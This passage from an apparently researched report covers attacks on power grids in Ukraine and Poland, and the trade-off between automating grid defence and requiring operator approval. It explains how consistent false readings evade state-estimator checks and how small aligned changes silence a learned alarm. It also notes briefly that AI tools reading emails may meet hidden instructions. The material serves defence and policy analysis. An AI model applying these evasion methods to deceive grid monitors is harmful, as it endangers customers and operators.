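The attackers also tried to disable protection relays, but failed. Dragos, the security company that Lee runs, believes they probably meant the blackout as a first step towards physical damage. If they had disabled the relays, staff who hurried to close the breakers might have reconnected equipment that had no protection against a short circuit. Attackers can also plan for manual restoration, so staff need to check the relays before they switch anything back on.

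### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that the farms lost contact with the distribution operators but kept generating power. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day, according to the report.

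At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to erase data across the company's network. Security software that monitors individual computers detected and automatically blocked the attempt. The same software had flagged a probable theft of passwords months earlier, yet someone returned and prepared the final attack. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions.

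The attackers also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped the plant's controllers at about 7 a.m. and locked the staff out, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. At about 7:30 they began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. No customer lost heat or electricity.

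The staff's response worked even though their diagnosis was wrong. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the main attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the grid was never at risk. The large heat plant serves about that many customers, so the minister may have meant the loss of that plant. The Record also reports that in July 2026 the main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service.

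### False readings that agree with one another

In Ukraine and Poland the attackers gave commands or broke equipment. In false data injection, an attacker instead changes the measurements, so that operators or software make the wrong decision themselves. The usual defence is the state estimator, the program that fits readings to a model of the grid. In its simplest form the model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state of the grid, normally the voltage angles at the buses. H is a matrix that gives the readings each state should produce, and e is the measurement error. The program finds the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings x̂ should produce. It then calculates the residuals, r = z − Hx̂. Large residuals indicate that at least one reading is wrong.

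In this example, the three identical lines that supply a city with 240 MW each have a meter, and a fourth meter measures the total. Because the lines are identical, a single number x, the flow on each line, describes the state, and H is the column (1, 1, 1, 3). The table leaves out ordinary measurement errors.

| Readings: three lines, then total (MW) | Estimated flow per line | Residuals | Result of the check |
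|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 240 (all true) | 80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Passes |
| 110, 80, 80, 240 (one false) | 82.5 | 27.5, −2.5, −2.5, −7.5 | Fails; the false meter stands out |
| 110, 110, 110, 330 (all false) | 110 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Passes |
| 110, 110, 110, 240 (three false) | 87.5 | 22.5, 22.5, 22.5, −22.5 | Fails; the culprit is unclear |

The readings in the third row pass because together they describe a possible state of the grid, just not the real one. In general, if an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state, then

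z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The estimate moves by c, which is 30 MW in the example, and the residuals do not change, including the part that comes from ordinary measurement errors. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter published this result in 2009. It changed how researchers think about bad-data checks, which engineers had designed to catch faulty meters.

If false readings put three lines above their 100 MW limit, a load-shedding controller would cut 30 MW of demand unnecessarily. False readings that hide a real overload may be worse. After a real fault on one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. If the readings show 90 MW on each of those lines and a total of 180 MW, nothing would prompt the operator, or a safety filter that uses the same estimate, to act.

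Such an attack is difficult because the attacker needs a good model of that part of the grid and control of every meter that could expose the false readings. In the last row, the attacker does not control the meter on the total, so the readings fail the check. Estimators commonly then discard the reading that fits worst, after correcting for how strongly each reading pulls the estimate towards itself. The total has the strongest pull, so after that correction it appears to fit worst, although it is the only true reading. Once it is removed, the three false readings agree perfectly on 110 MW. An independent meter is therefore much more useful if a disagreement with it blocks automatic action until someone has found the cause.

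### What a detector can check

The consistency check looks at one snapshot at a time, while a learned detector can also use timing. A city's demand rarely jumps from 240 to 330 MW within a few seconds, so a model trained on past readings would flag the change. A patient attacker can instead raise the false readings by 1 MW a minute and reach 330 MW in an hour and a half.

Grid frequency provides another check, though it is better at exposing large false readings about the whole grid than small local ones. If demand really rose by 90 MW and the meters at power stations showed no increase in output, frequency should fall. On the 25 GW system used earlier, a 90 MW deficit would lower it by only about 0.02 Hz per second, which ordinary variation could hide. A false deficit of 2 GW would imply a fall of 0.5 Hz per second, which a frequency meter almost anywhere on the grid could disprove.

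Independent sensors are the most direct check, but two meters that send their data over the same link are not independent, because one break-in can falsify both readings. Engineers can easily overlook a shared link, as the Polish attacks showed. The attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm whose only connection to it was a shared communication network that the industry had treated as secure.

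A detection rate measured on simulated attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will work against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 simulated attacks. An attacker who can test against a copy of it will keep searching for the one it misses and then use only that one, so the detector's real success rate could be close to zero. False alarms are also a problem, as they are with instability warnings, because a detector may run for years before the first attack, and every alarm before then is false.

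Signs of a break-in may be easier to find than false readings, because attackers usually spend weeks or months preparing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* lists 548 observable traces that the 2016 Ukrainian attack left before the blackout. It rates 353 of them as having had a better chance of being noticed in the 300 days beforehand. But the analysts knew in hindsight what to look for, and their count doesn't show how often harmless activity leaves similar traces, which would determine the false-alarm rate.

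Saman Zonouz, who leads the DerGuard project at Georgia Tech, works on detecting both security weaknesses and attacks. "DER" stands for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes a project from his laboratory, probably DerGuard, that looked for security weaknesses in solar inverters and similar devices. Another project combines AI with detailed knowledge of how power systems operate to detect attacks in near real time. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either. Looking for weaknesses in an inverter before it goes into service has one clear advantage over detecting an attack later, because a false alarm then wastes only an engineer's time.

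### Small changes that mislead a learned model

An attacker may be able to hide a dangerous state from a learned model by changing each reading only slightly. Suppose a model uses 100 readings, each expressed as a percentage deviation from normal. It multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. A dangerous state scores 5.

Random meter errors mostly cancel out. If each reading is typically off by 1%, the score is typically off by

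0.1 × 1 × √100 = 1

so random errors would almost never hide a score of 5. An attacker can make every error push in the same direction, and then the score changes by

0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10

The total falls from 5 to −5 and the alarm disappears, although no single reading has changed by more than an ordinary meter error. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often respond to small changes as a sum would. In 2018 Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Deepjyoti Deka showed that subtle changes of this kind mislead models that classify disturbances in power quality and models that forecast buildings' demand. Georgia Tech reports that researchers in Zonouz's laboratory have also tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data in several studies.

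The attacker in the example needs to control more than half the readings to silence the alarm. Controlling only ten lowers the score from 5 to 4, and the alarm stays on. Separating the sensors' communication links therefore protects a learned model as well as a state estimator, because one break-in then reaches only a few sensors.

Engineers can also lower the alarm threshold from 0 to just below −5, so that the model still detects this state when all 100 readings are false. The model then also raises an alarm for every safe state that scores between −5 and 0, and these false alarms harm customers if it acts on them automatically. Training the model on deliberately altered examples can reduce this harm, but may not protect against alterations left out of the training. For small networks, the verification methods described in the previous section can prove that no change below a given size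 will alter the model's answer.

The state estimator and the learned model can protect each other to some extent. Changes that mislead the model will often fail the estimator's consistency check, because they don't match any possible state of the grid. An attacker then has to find changes that mislead the model and also pass the check, which leaves fewer options but doesn't rule the attack out.

### How much to automate the defence

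The strongest argument for automatic defence is speed. The 2016 program finished in 45 seconds, while an operator with an advisory tool might need eight minutes just to respond to an overload. Attackers are also automating the earlier stages of their attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI recommends that organisations automate core containment steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected computers, and have security staff review what happened afterwards.

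Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. She also quotes an earlier FBI warning that lists energy among the industries attackers have targeted since August with ARTEX, an automated hacking tool. The notice of 5 December covers break-ins from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. It reports no blackout or tampering with grid equipment, though the attackers in Ukraine also began by stealing passwords.

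Blocking an attacker's access is fairly safe to automate. At the Polish heat plant it stopped the destruction of data, and a false alarm would have inconvenienced only a few employees. In Ukraine in 2015, software that cut off remote control after the first few unexpected commands might have kept many substations connected, because a breaker that receives no command stays as it is.

Isolating too many systems at once can do harm. An attacker could cut the control room off from its substations by provoking isolation, for example by making ordinary traffic look like an attack just before a storm. The Polish wind and solar farms ran without contact and nothing went wrong, but during a slow overload cascade the same loss of contact would have left operators unable to respond. Isolating one workstation or one substation at a time limits this risk.

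Giving a controller authority to disconnect customers makes it a more valuable target. Fixed load-shedding relays measure frequency or voltage locally, so an attacker has to falsify the readings of many relays, or take them over, to cause a large blackout. PNNL's learned controller for the 300-bus grid could cut load at 46 buses from one place, so an attacker who controlled its software or incoming data could do the same. False data could cause even a correctly working controller to black out a city in response to an emergency that didn't exist.

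The local check proposed earlier, in which each substation measures frequency before it carries out a command to shed load, would also help against these attacks. While frequency is normal, false data sent to the central controller couldn't disconnect anyone through load-shedding commands. The check works less well for line overloads, because a substation's own readings don't show whether a line 100 km away is overloaded.

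Dividing authority also limits the damage an attacker can do. E-ISAC and SANS recommend restricting each operator's workstation to one part of the grid and having the software ask the operator to confirm a command. Similarly, if four controllers each covered a quarter of the grid, an attacker who took over one could reach only that quarter. But E-ISAC and SANS also describe the attackers in Ukraine as "co-adaptive", meaning that they adjusted to each company's defences, and such attackers would probably try to take over all four controllers.

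The FBI is stricter about AI tools that read outside material such as emails and invoices, which may contain hidden instructions. It says such a tool must be unable to change system settings unless a person validates the change. This advice would apply to a control-room assistant built on a language model if it read messages from power companies or contractors. An emergency load-shedding controller can't wait for a person, so it needs the independent local check instead.

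### Working without the control system

CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation, which is harder to handle than one that has stopped. E-ISAC and SANS recommend being able to shut off automated control for whole sections of the grid and run them manually. For a learned controller, the switch that does this should physically disconnect it from the breakers, because an on-screen stop button is of little use if attackers control the screen.

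Manual operation lets staff monitor and control equipment without relying on the network. At a substation, they can look at a breaker's position, read a meter on the equipment itself and report by phone. Local relays keep protecting the lines in the meantime, unless attackers have reached the relays. In Poland, attackers disabled protection and control relays in two cases.

Switching substations by hand is slow. One of the Ukrainian companies reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. If a crew needs an hour to reach a substation and switch it, ten crews need three hours for 30 substations, and a company that cut its field staff after automating would take longer. Crews working at this pace can restore a grid but can't stop a frequency cascade, so the fast defences have to keep working without the central software.

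Lee and Conway suggest that operators who detect tampering could stop planned maintenance and run the grid more conservatively until they have checked the equipment. Operators might also switch off a line, much as California's utilities do when fire risk is high. These decisions cost money or reduce supply, so operators need to know in advance that they have the authority to make them.

Operators also need practice, and drills with blank screens cover only the easier case, in which they know something is wrong. Staff at the Polish heat plant could see that their turbine had stopped, but during false data injection, every display may look normal while two lines carry 120 MW each. A useful drill would include false readings and let operators discover the problem from a phone call or an on-site meter.

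## Which decisions to automate and which to leave to operators

The time available matters most in deciding whether to automate an action. An operator choosing tomorrow's substation layout has the minutes needed to check a screen against a phone call or an on-site meter, but nobody does while frequency is falling by half a hertz per second. Between those extremes, engineers can have software advise operators, act only with their approval, act unless they veto it, or act on its own. Automating an action that software can take in a second may still be a bad idea if the action is often wrong, and an action that can wait an hour may be so minor that asking an operator about it wastes attention.

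### How the four degrees compare

| Degree | Time it needs | Actions it suits | Measurements it needs | Who should answer for a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | About eight minutes or more | Costly or hard to undo | Can be incomplete if the operator has other sources | The company, and the operator who chose the action |
| Approval | A few minutes | Costly or hard to undo, with many steps | Good enough for the software to plan, plus a separate source for the operator's check | The same, if the operator had time to judge the proposal |
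| Veto | A fixed delay of at least a minute or two | Moderately costly, but worse to omit than to take needlessly | Reliable even when nobody is watching | Mainly the company that chose the delay |
| Automatic control | Milliseconds to seconds | Cheap, easy to undo, or far less harmful than waiting | Redundant and preferably local | The company that approved the rule and its limits |

If an attacker locks operators out of their workstations, actions that require their approval will not happen, and actions that they could otherwise veto will happen automatically. Engineers therefore have to decide which failure they would rather have for each kind of action.

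How easily an action can be reversed depends partly on the equipment. A breaker can disconnect a shunt reactor as fast as it connected it, while a power station that has tripped may need hours to restart. Reconnecting a district can be quick, but that doesn't undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment stopped. Reversing an action also requires noticing that it was wrong, and a controller that relies on a faulty meter won't detect or correct its own mistake.

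Poor measurements are a reason to involve a person only if that person has other information.

### A test for acting without approval

When software raises an alarm and proposes an action, waiting for approval may let a real emergency get out of hand, while acting at once may disrupt customers for nothing. On average, acting without approval costs less when

p·d·C > (1 − p)·r·w

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, d is the chance that approval comes too late, and C is the loss that a timely action avoids, minus the cost of the action itself. The share of needless actions that an operator would stop is r, and w is the cost of each needless action. The left side is the average cost of waiting for approval, and the right side is the average saving from the operator's review. The test assumes that operators never veto a correct action.

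The table works through two cases with illustrative numbers. Costs are in megawatt-hours of lost supply.

| | Fast emergency | Slow emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that approval comes too late (d) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Loss avoided (C) | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of needless actions an operator would stop (r) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of a needless action (w) | 100 | 100 |
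| Cost of waiting, p·d·C | 450 | 2.5 |
| Saving from review, (1 − p)·r·w | 72 | 72 |
| Better choice | Automatic control | Approval |

In the slow emergency, automatic control is worse than ignoring the alarm. Out of ten alarms, acting on the one real alarm saves 500 MWh, but acting on the nine false ones loses 900 MWh, for an average net loss of 40 MWh per alarm. If an operator must approve each action, the operator stops most of the needless ones, saving about 30 MWh per alarm on average. In the fast emergency, automatic control saves 410 MWh per alarm, while requiring approval saves only 32 MWh.

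The fast case assumes that approval comes too late in 90% of real emergencies, but with the other numbers unchanged, automatic control is better whenever that share is above about 14%.

### Where the test can mislead

The test compares automatic control only with approval, so it can favour one of them even when both are worse than doing nothing. If only one alarm in 100 is real, the two sides of the test in the fast emergency become 45 and about 79, which favours approval. But approval would arrive too late 90% of the time, and the needless actions that operators approved would do more harm than the few timely ones prevented. The remedy is a better alarm, such as one that runs only after a severe fault.

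Operators sometimes reject correct actions. If they reject a share v of those they see in time, d becomes d + (1 − d)·v. With v = 0.1, d rises from 0.05 to 0.145. The slow emergency still favours approval, by 72 to about 7. If the loss were 5,000 MWh instead of 500, the left side would be 72.5, and these rejections would be just enough to favour automatic control.

The values of d and r also depend on each other, because giving operators less time makes approval faster but lets more needless actions through.

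The harm from a needless action is easy to underestimate because some actions can themselves start a cascade. Suppose needlessly switching a line normally loses 100 MWh but has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that loses 50,000 MWh. The average loss is then 600 MWh. In the fast emergency, this raises the saving from review to 432 MWh, almost as much as the 450 MWh lost by waiting. C is just as uncertain, because a few very large blackouts account for much of the average and each utility has seen few or none of them.

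A veto can do better than either automatic control or approval. Suppose C is 5,000 and approval comes too late 30% of the time, often because the operator is busy with something else. Automatic control then gains 410 MWh per alarm and approval gains 332 MWh. If a fixed delay is too long in only 5% of emergencies and lets the operator stop 60% of needless actions, a veto gains 439 MWh. This gain depends on the operator noticing the announcement. If it is buried among 1,000 alarms, the software has automatic control in practice. A veto is also the least studied of the four degrees, and neither the switching competitions nor PNNL's load-shedding studies tested one.

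### Eight kinds of decision

The table below applies these considerations to the main actions against a cascade. Redispatch means changing how much each power station produces.

| Decision | Time available | Effect of a wrong action | Suitable degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reactors | Seconds to minutes | Usually small and quickly reversible | Automatic control by a fixed local rule |
| Load shedding in a frequency or voltage collapse | Seconds | Needless outages, or higher voltage | Automatic control by relays, with any learned controller behind a local check |
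| Load shedding in a slow overload or shortage | Minutes to hours | Needless outages | Veto if a line is close to tripping, otherwise approval |
| Line switching | Typically 10 to 20 minutes early in a cascade | Can start or worsen a cascade | Approval after a separate N-1 study |
| Redispatch | Minutes to hours | Mostly money, sometimes an imbalance | Automatic control for small balancing changes, approval for large ones |
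| Islanding | Under a second once generators lose synchronism, hours if planned | One side may black out | Automatic control by relays, advice for a planned split |
| Safety shutoffs | Days for a planned shutoff, a tenth of a second for a fault | Outages without a fire risk to justify them | Advice for planned shutoffs, automatic control for fast-trip settings that staff have armed |
| Restoration | Hours | Damaged equipment or a second collapse | Advice |

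Switching shunt reactors is the clearest case for automation, and manual switching was too slow in Spain in April 2025. Suppose a needless switching does as much harm as losing 1 MWh of supply, and preventing a cascade avoids losing 5,000 MWh. Even if only one alarm in 100 is real and operator approval comes too late just 5% of the time, waiting for approval loses an average of 2.5 MWh per alarm, while the review avoids a loss of only 0.8 MWh. Operators still have to turn off the automatic control when the grid is weak, because it may switch the reactor in and out repeatedly.

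The case for a veto in a slow overload is less obvious. In the three-line example, two lines carry 120% of their limit, and there is a 64% chance that at least one trips at the next step. A needless 40 MW cut lasting an hour leaves 40 MWh of demand unserved. A five-hour blackout of the whole city leaves 1,200 MWh unserved, so a timely cut saves 1,160 MWh. Ten minutes may be enough for approval in most cases, but if approval comes too late one time in ten, waiting loses about 74 MWh on average, while review saves only about 12 MWh by avoiding needless cuts. A five-minute veto would give the operator time to find a better remedy, such as starting a local plant, and the cut would still go ahead if the operator were busy.

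During a power shortage, operators know hours ahead roughly how much demand they must disconnect, so requiring their approval for a planned rota of outages has almost no drawback.

Line switching seems better left to operators, even though it disconnects nobody when it works, because most of the agents in Sami and colleagues' largest test did worse than taking no action. A utility might make an exception for a few switching actions that engineers have studied under many conditions. Automating these would be closer to a remedial action scheme than to a learned controller that is free to choose any line.

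Whether to automate a redispatch decision depends more on the size of the change than on its type. Swissgrid already automates small balancing changes, but a mistaken order to shut down a large power station is harder to correct.

### What remains for people

Even with fast automatic defences, people must decide which districts a controller may disconnect, how much it may cut, and how many extra megawatts are worth losing to protect a hospital. These choices determine w in the test and can't be derived from grid measurements.

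Staff also arm and disable remedial action schemes. A scheme that helps on a summer afternoon can do harm during restoration, and maintenance changes which outages it can handle. Arming a scheme takes seconds, but deciding whether to arm it may take hours of study, so the decision is a good use of an operator's judgement.

Operators handle events that the software's designers didn't anticipate. The workers at the Polish heat plant, for example, recovered from a cyberattack they had mistaken for a contractor's error. A learned controller can take only the actions it is permitted.

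Load shedding still needs people after the order goes out. *Managing periods of bulk power system instability*, from MRO, the reliability organisation for central North America, describes how companies rotate the circuits they disconnect and report how much demand they actually shed, so that the coordinator can check the total. A feeder may carry less demand than the plan assumes, and the coordinator then has to ask for more. Companies practise this in regular drills and on simulators.

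Restoring supply requires crews in the field, phone calls between companies and decisions about which equipment is safe to use. Someone also has to answer to the public afterwards. Customers who lost power in freezing weather will want to know why the utility gave its controller the authority to act, and publishing the controller's logs won't explain that.

### North American rules on operators and automatic schemes

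NERC's standards become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission operator (the company) to maintain reliability by acting itself or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* contains the equivalent duty for reliability coordinators, which oversee several companies' grids.

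Neither duty requires a person to carry out every action. A company may cite the settings of its automatically switched equipment to show that it dealt with an exceeded limit. Software may therefore open its owner's breakers, but only a person can give another company an order under this standard, because NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. The other company must obey unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

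Several smaller provisions affect AI tools. Transmission operators must monitor the status of remedial action schemes and assess the grid at least every 30 minutes. Assessing it only that often is too slow to follow a cascade whose generations are 10 to 20 minutes apart. Companies must also give control room staff authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI adviser counts as such a tool, an operator could stop technicians from taking it down for an update just before a storm.

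NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) describes the closest thing to an approval process for automatic grid control. Before a new or functionally changed scheme enters service, its owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must fix every reliability problem the coordinator finds. Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and owners test most schemes at least every six years. If a scheme acts, or fails to act when expected, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened.

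A central load-shedding controller that uses machine learning would probably come under this standard, because NERC's glossary exempts load shedding only when it consists entirely of separate local relays. But the glossary also describes a remedial action scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions, which does not fit a neural network that responds to whatever it measures very well.

Retraining is a bigger difficulty because the standard counts any change to a scheme's logic, other than correcting an error, as a functional modification. Song and colleagues found that their stability model worked much better when trained separately for each month. If a controller also needed monthly retraining, and each new version counted as a change of logic, the coordinator could still be reviewing January's version in April. Engineers might avoid this by asking the coordinator to approve a set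 of versions in advance, or by limiting updates to a few parameters with proven bounds.

The standard also limits how much authority a scheme can have. For most schemes, planners must show that if one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid stays stable, no cascade follows, and flows and voltages remain within limits. For a learned controller, planners would have to assume that the neural network may order the worst action its equipment allows. PNNL's controller for the 300-bus grid could cut load at 46 buses, so engineers would probably need separate limits on the total cut to meet this requirement.

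This test is sensible, but it protects the grid rather than individual customers. A scheme that needlessly disconnected a 40 MW district could pass, because losing 40 MW would not destabilise a large grid. Utilities and their state regulators would have to set separate limits on that harm.

### Cybersecurity standards and NERC's roadmap

NERC also maintains mandatory cybersecurity standards, which divide grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact, with the lightest requirements for low-impact systems. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) concludes that most of the technology running the grid now falls outside the stricter categories. An attacker could combine many small break-ins into a large effect. The December 2025 attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms illustrates this risk, although the farms kept generating.

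To produce the roadmap, NERC's staff started with 34 security risks, surveyed the industry, and assessed 22 of the risks in full. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication) for all interactive remote access. They also want to extend protection to the often unencrypted control data that crosses public telecommunications networks. A wide-area learned controller would depend on these links, and false data could lead it to shed load.

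According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), NERC's brief for the roadmap listed AI among the emerging risks, but the main recommendations cover access, communications and basic security, and none sets requirements for AI models. That is reasonable as a first step, because someone with a stolen password can misuse any controller, whether or not it uses AI. One recommendation does bear directly on AI tools, because NERC wants to give high priority to a project on standards for outside cloud services, where many companies run large models.

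The roadmap only makes recommendations, but FERC approved two sets of binding changes in March 2026. *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (FERC, 2026) addresses coordinated attacks on low-impact facilities. In the other order, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that accommodate virtualization, which is running several software-based computers on one physical machine. Both orders took effect on 26 May 2026. Under NERC's implementation plan, companies must comply with the virtualization standards from July 2028 but may adopt them earlier.

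Virtualization would make it easier to keep a tested backup of a controller ready to run. But if the backup shares a physical machine with the original, one hardware failure can stop both. Some older devices cannot meet every security requirement, and the new standards let their owners use alternative protection without prior approval. FERC was concerned that nobody would oversee these exceptions, so it ordered NERC to develop clear criteria and mandatory reporting.

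### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

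The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or assists users does not have a safety function.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, applies the idea to particular tools. Under the draft, a system counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a company that a member state has designated as critical, a test that the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according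 to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

| Example in the draft guidelines | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Cameras, radar or drone control that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
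| Forecasting demand or grid imbalances | No |
| Monitoring networks for cyberattacks only | No |

The first and fourth examples are hard to tell apart, because a model that flags signs of instability for an operator could fit either. The difference may be how much the control room relies on the model, since the guidelines exclude tools that are not essential for safe operation. If so, a tool could gradually become high-risk as operators stop doing their own checks.

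The European Commission explains that a provider cannot exempt a high-risk system just by requiring human involvement. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by adding an approval button that operators press without thinking. TenneT's GridOptions would probably fall outside the high-risk category because it helps choose the next day's grid layout and does not directly protect anything.

A learned load-shedding controller is more likely to be high-risk. Its owner might disagree, because the draft says to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, and fixed relays would usually remain in place behind the controller. But the relays can't undo an unnecessary power cut made by the controller, so a classification that treated them as a complete safeguard would ignore that danger.

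Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve each action an electricity system takes. It requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An automatic controller could therefore comply if staff can set its limits, monitor it and switch it off.

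Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 exempts models of AI system that were on the market before the deadline from the new duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, retraining could change the behaviour of a controller installed in 2027 for years without the controller having to meet the rules for a new one.

### New York's audit

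New York's Public Service Commission is starting more simply, by finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026 it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a written inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks.

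The commission is concerned about a "growing dependency" on AI. The risks it names include invented answers, bias, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", a tendency to fail when conditions change. Most known uses have little to do with automatic control. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding faulty equipment. Other utilities use it to predict outages or analyse drone images of vegetation.

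The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives. This includes most of the advisory tools that the European draft leaves out. A broad definition suits an inventory because listing a harmless tool has little downside. But a list of uses will show little about control unless it also records whether each tool advises or acts, what happens if nobody responds, and who can switch it off.

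An inventory could also reveal tools whose role has changed. A forecast that began as one input among many may still be listed as advice, even though it now determines which lines a utility switches off and staff approve the result every time.

### The case for automating more

The best-documented case for wider automation comes from the investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's expert panel found manual voltage control too slow for the final seconds, and some other countries already automate part of it. After the 2003 blackout, the US–Canada task force reached a similar conclusion about load shedding and recommended wider use of automatic protection. In both blackouts, a technically available action was not taken in time.

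The argument for automation will probably get stronger as grids lose inertia, because frequency will fall faster while operators' reaction times stay the same. Huang and colleagues add that a learned controller can choose a better response than fixed relays, as theirs did in nearly all simulated faults on the 300-bus grid.

The investigators' recommendations support Huang and colleagues' conclusion less directly than they may seem to. They concern reactors, voltage control and relays, which follow rules that engineers can inspect. They show that people were too slow, but they don't show that a neural network would have done better than a well-chosen rule. A utility could accept that operators are too slow and still use no machine learning in the final seconds.

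Fixed rules fail too, as in Spain, where load shedding made the voltage problem worse. This is a good reason to let learned models help choose the rules beforehand, while an operator or engineer has time to review them.

### The case for keeping approval

NERC holds that the operator should have the final input. Marot and colleagues defend human control of the French grid on grounds of coordination, responsibility and accountability. Pursley, Brown and Stephens, three members of MRO's advisory council who work for utilities and a grid operator, make a related argument in *When manual load shedding is necessary*. They describe load shedding as a last resort that trained operators decide on while managing several problems at once.

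One reason to leave some decisions to operators is that they may know things the software's data may not include, such as that a crew is working near a breaker, a neighbouring company is about to start a plant, or a hospital's backup generator is out of order. The 2021 Texas power crisis also shows that people can order drastic load shedding in time, though operators there had only a few minutes to spare.

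Operators sometimes fail to act even when they have more time. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had about 25 minutes between the third line trip and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, but they did not shed load. A request to approve load shedding might have helped them if it was based on good data, but not if the software relied on the same failed alarm system.

Accountability requires that a named person or company chose the rule, had the information to judge it, and can change it. It does not require an operator to approve each action as it happens, since relays have disconnected customers automatically for decades and the companies that set them remain responsible. Asking an operator for approval within a few seconds can even weaken accountability, because the company can then blame someone who had no real chance to refuse.

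Supporters of operator approval and supporters of autonomous control disagree most about slow overloads, where an operator has several minutes to respond and a late answer could be very expensive. Utilities could settle part of this by including some bad recommendations in simulator training and measuring how often operators catch them and how quickly they answer. A utility whose operators catch most bad recommendations and answer within five minutes has a good reason to keep requiring their approval. If operators approve nearly everything and sometimes answer after the line has tripped, the utility would do better to focus on the limits on the software.
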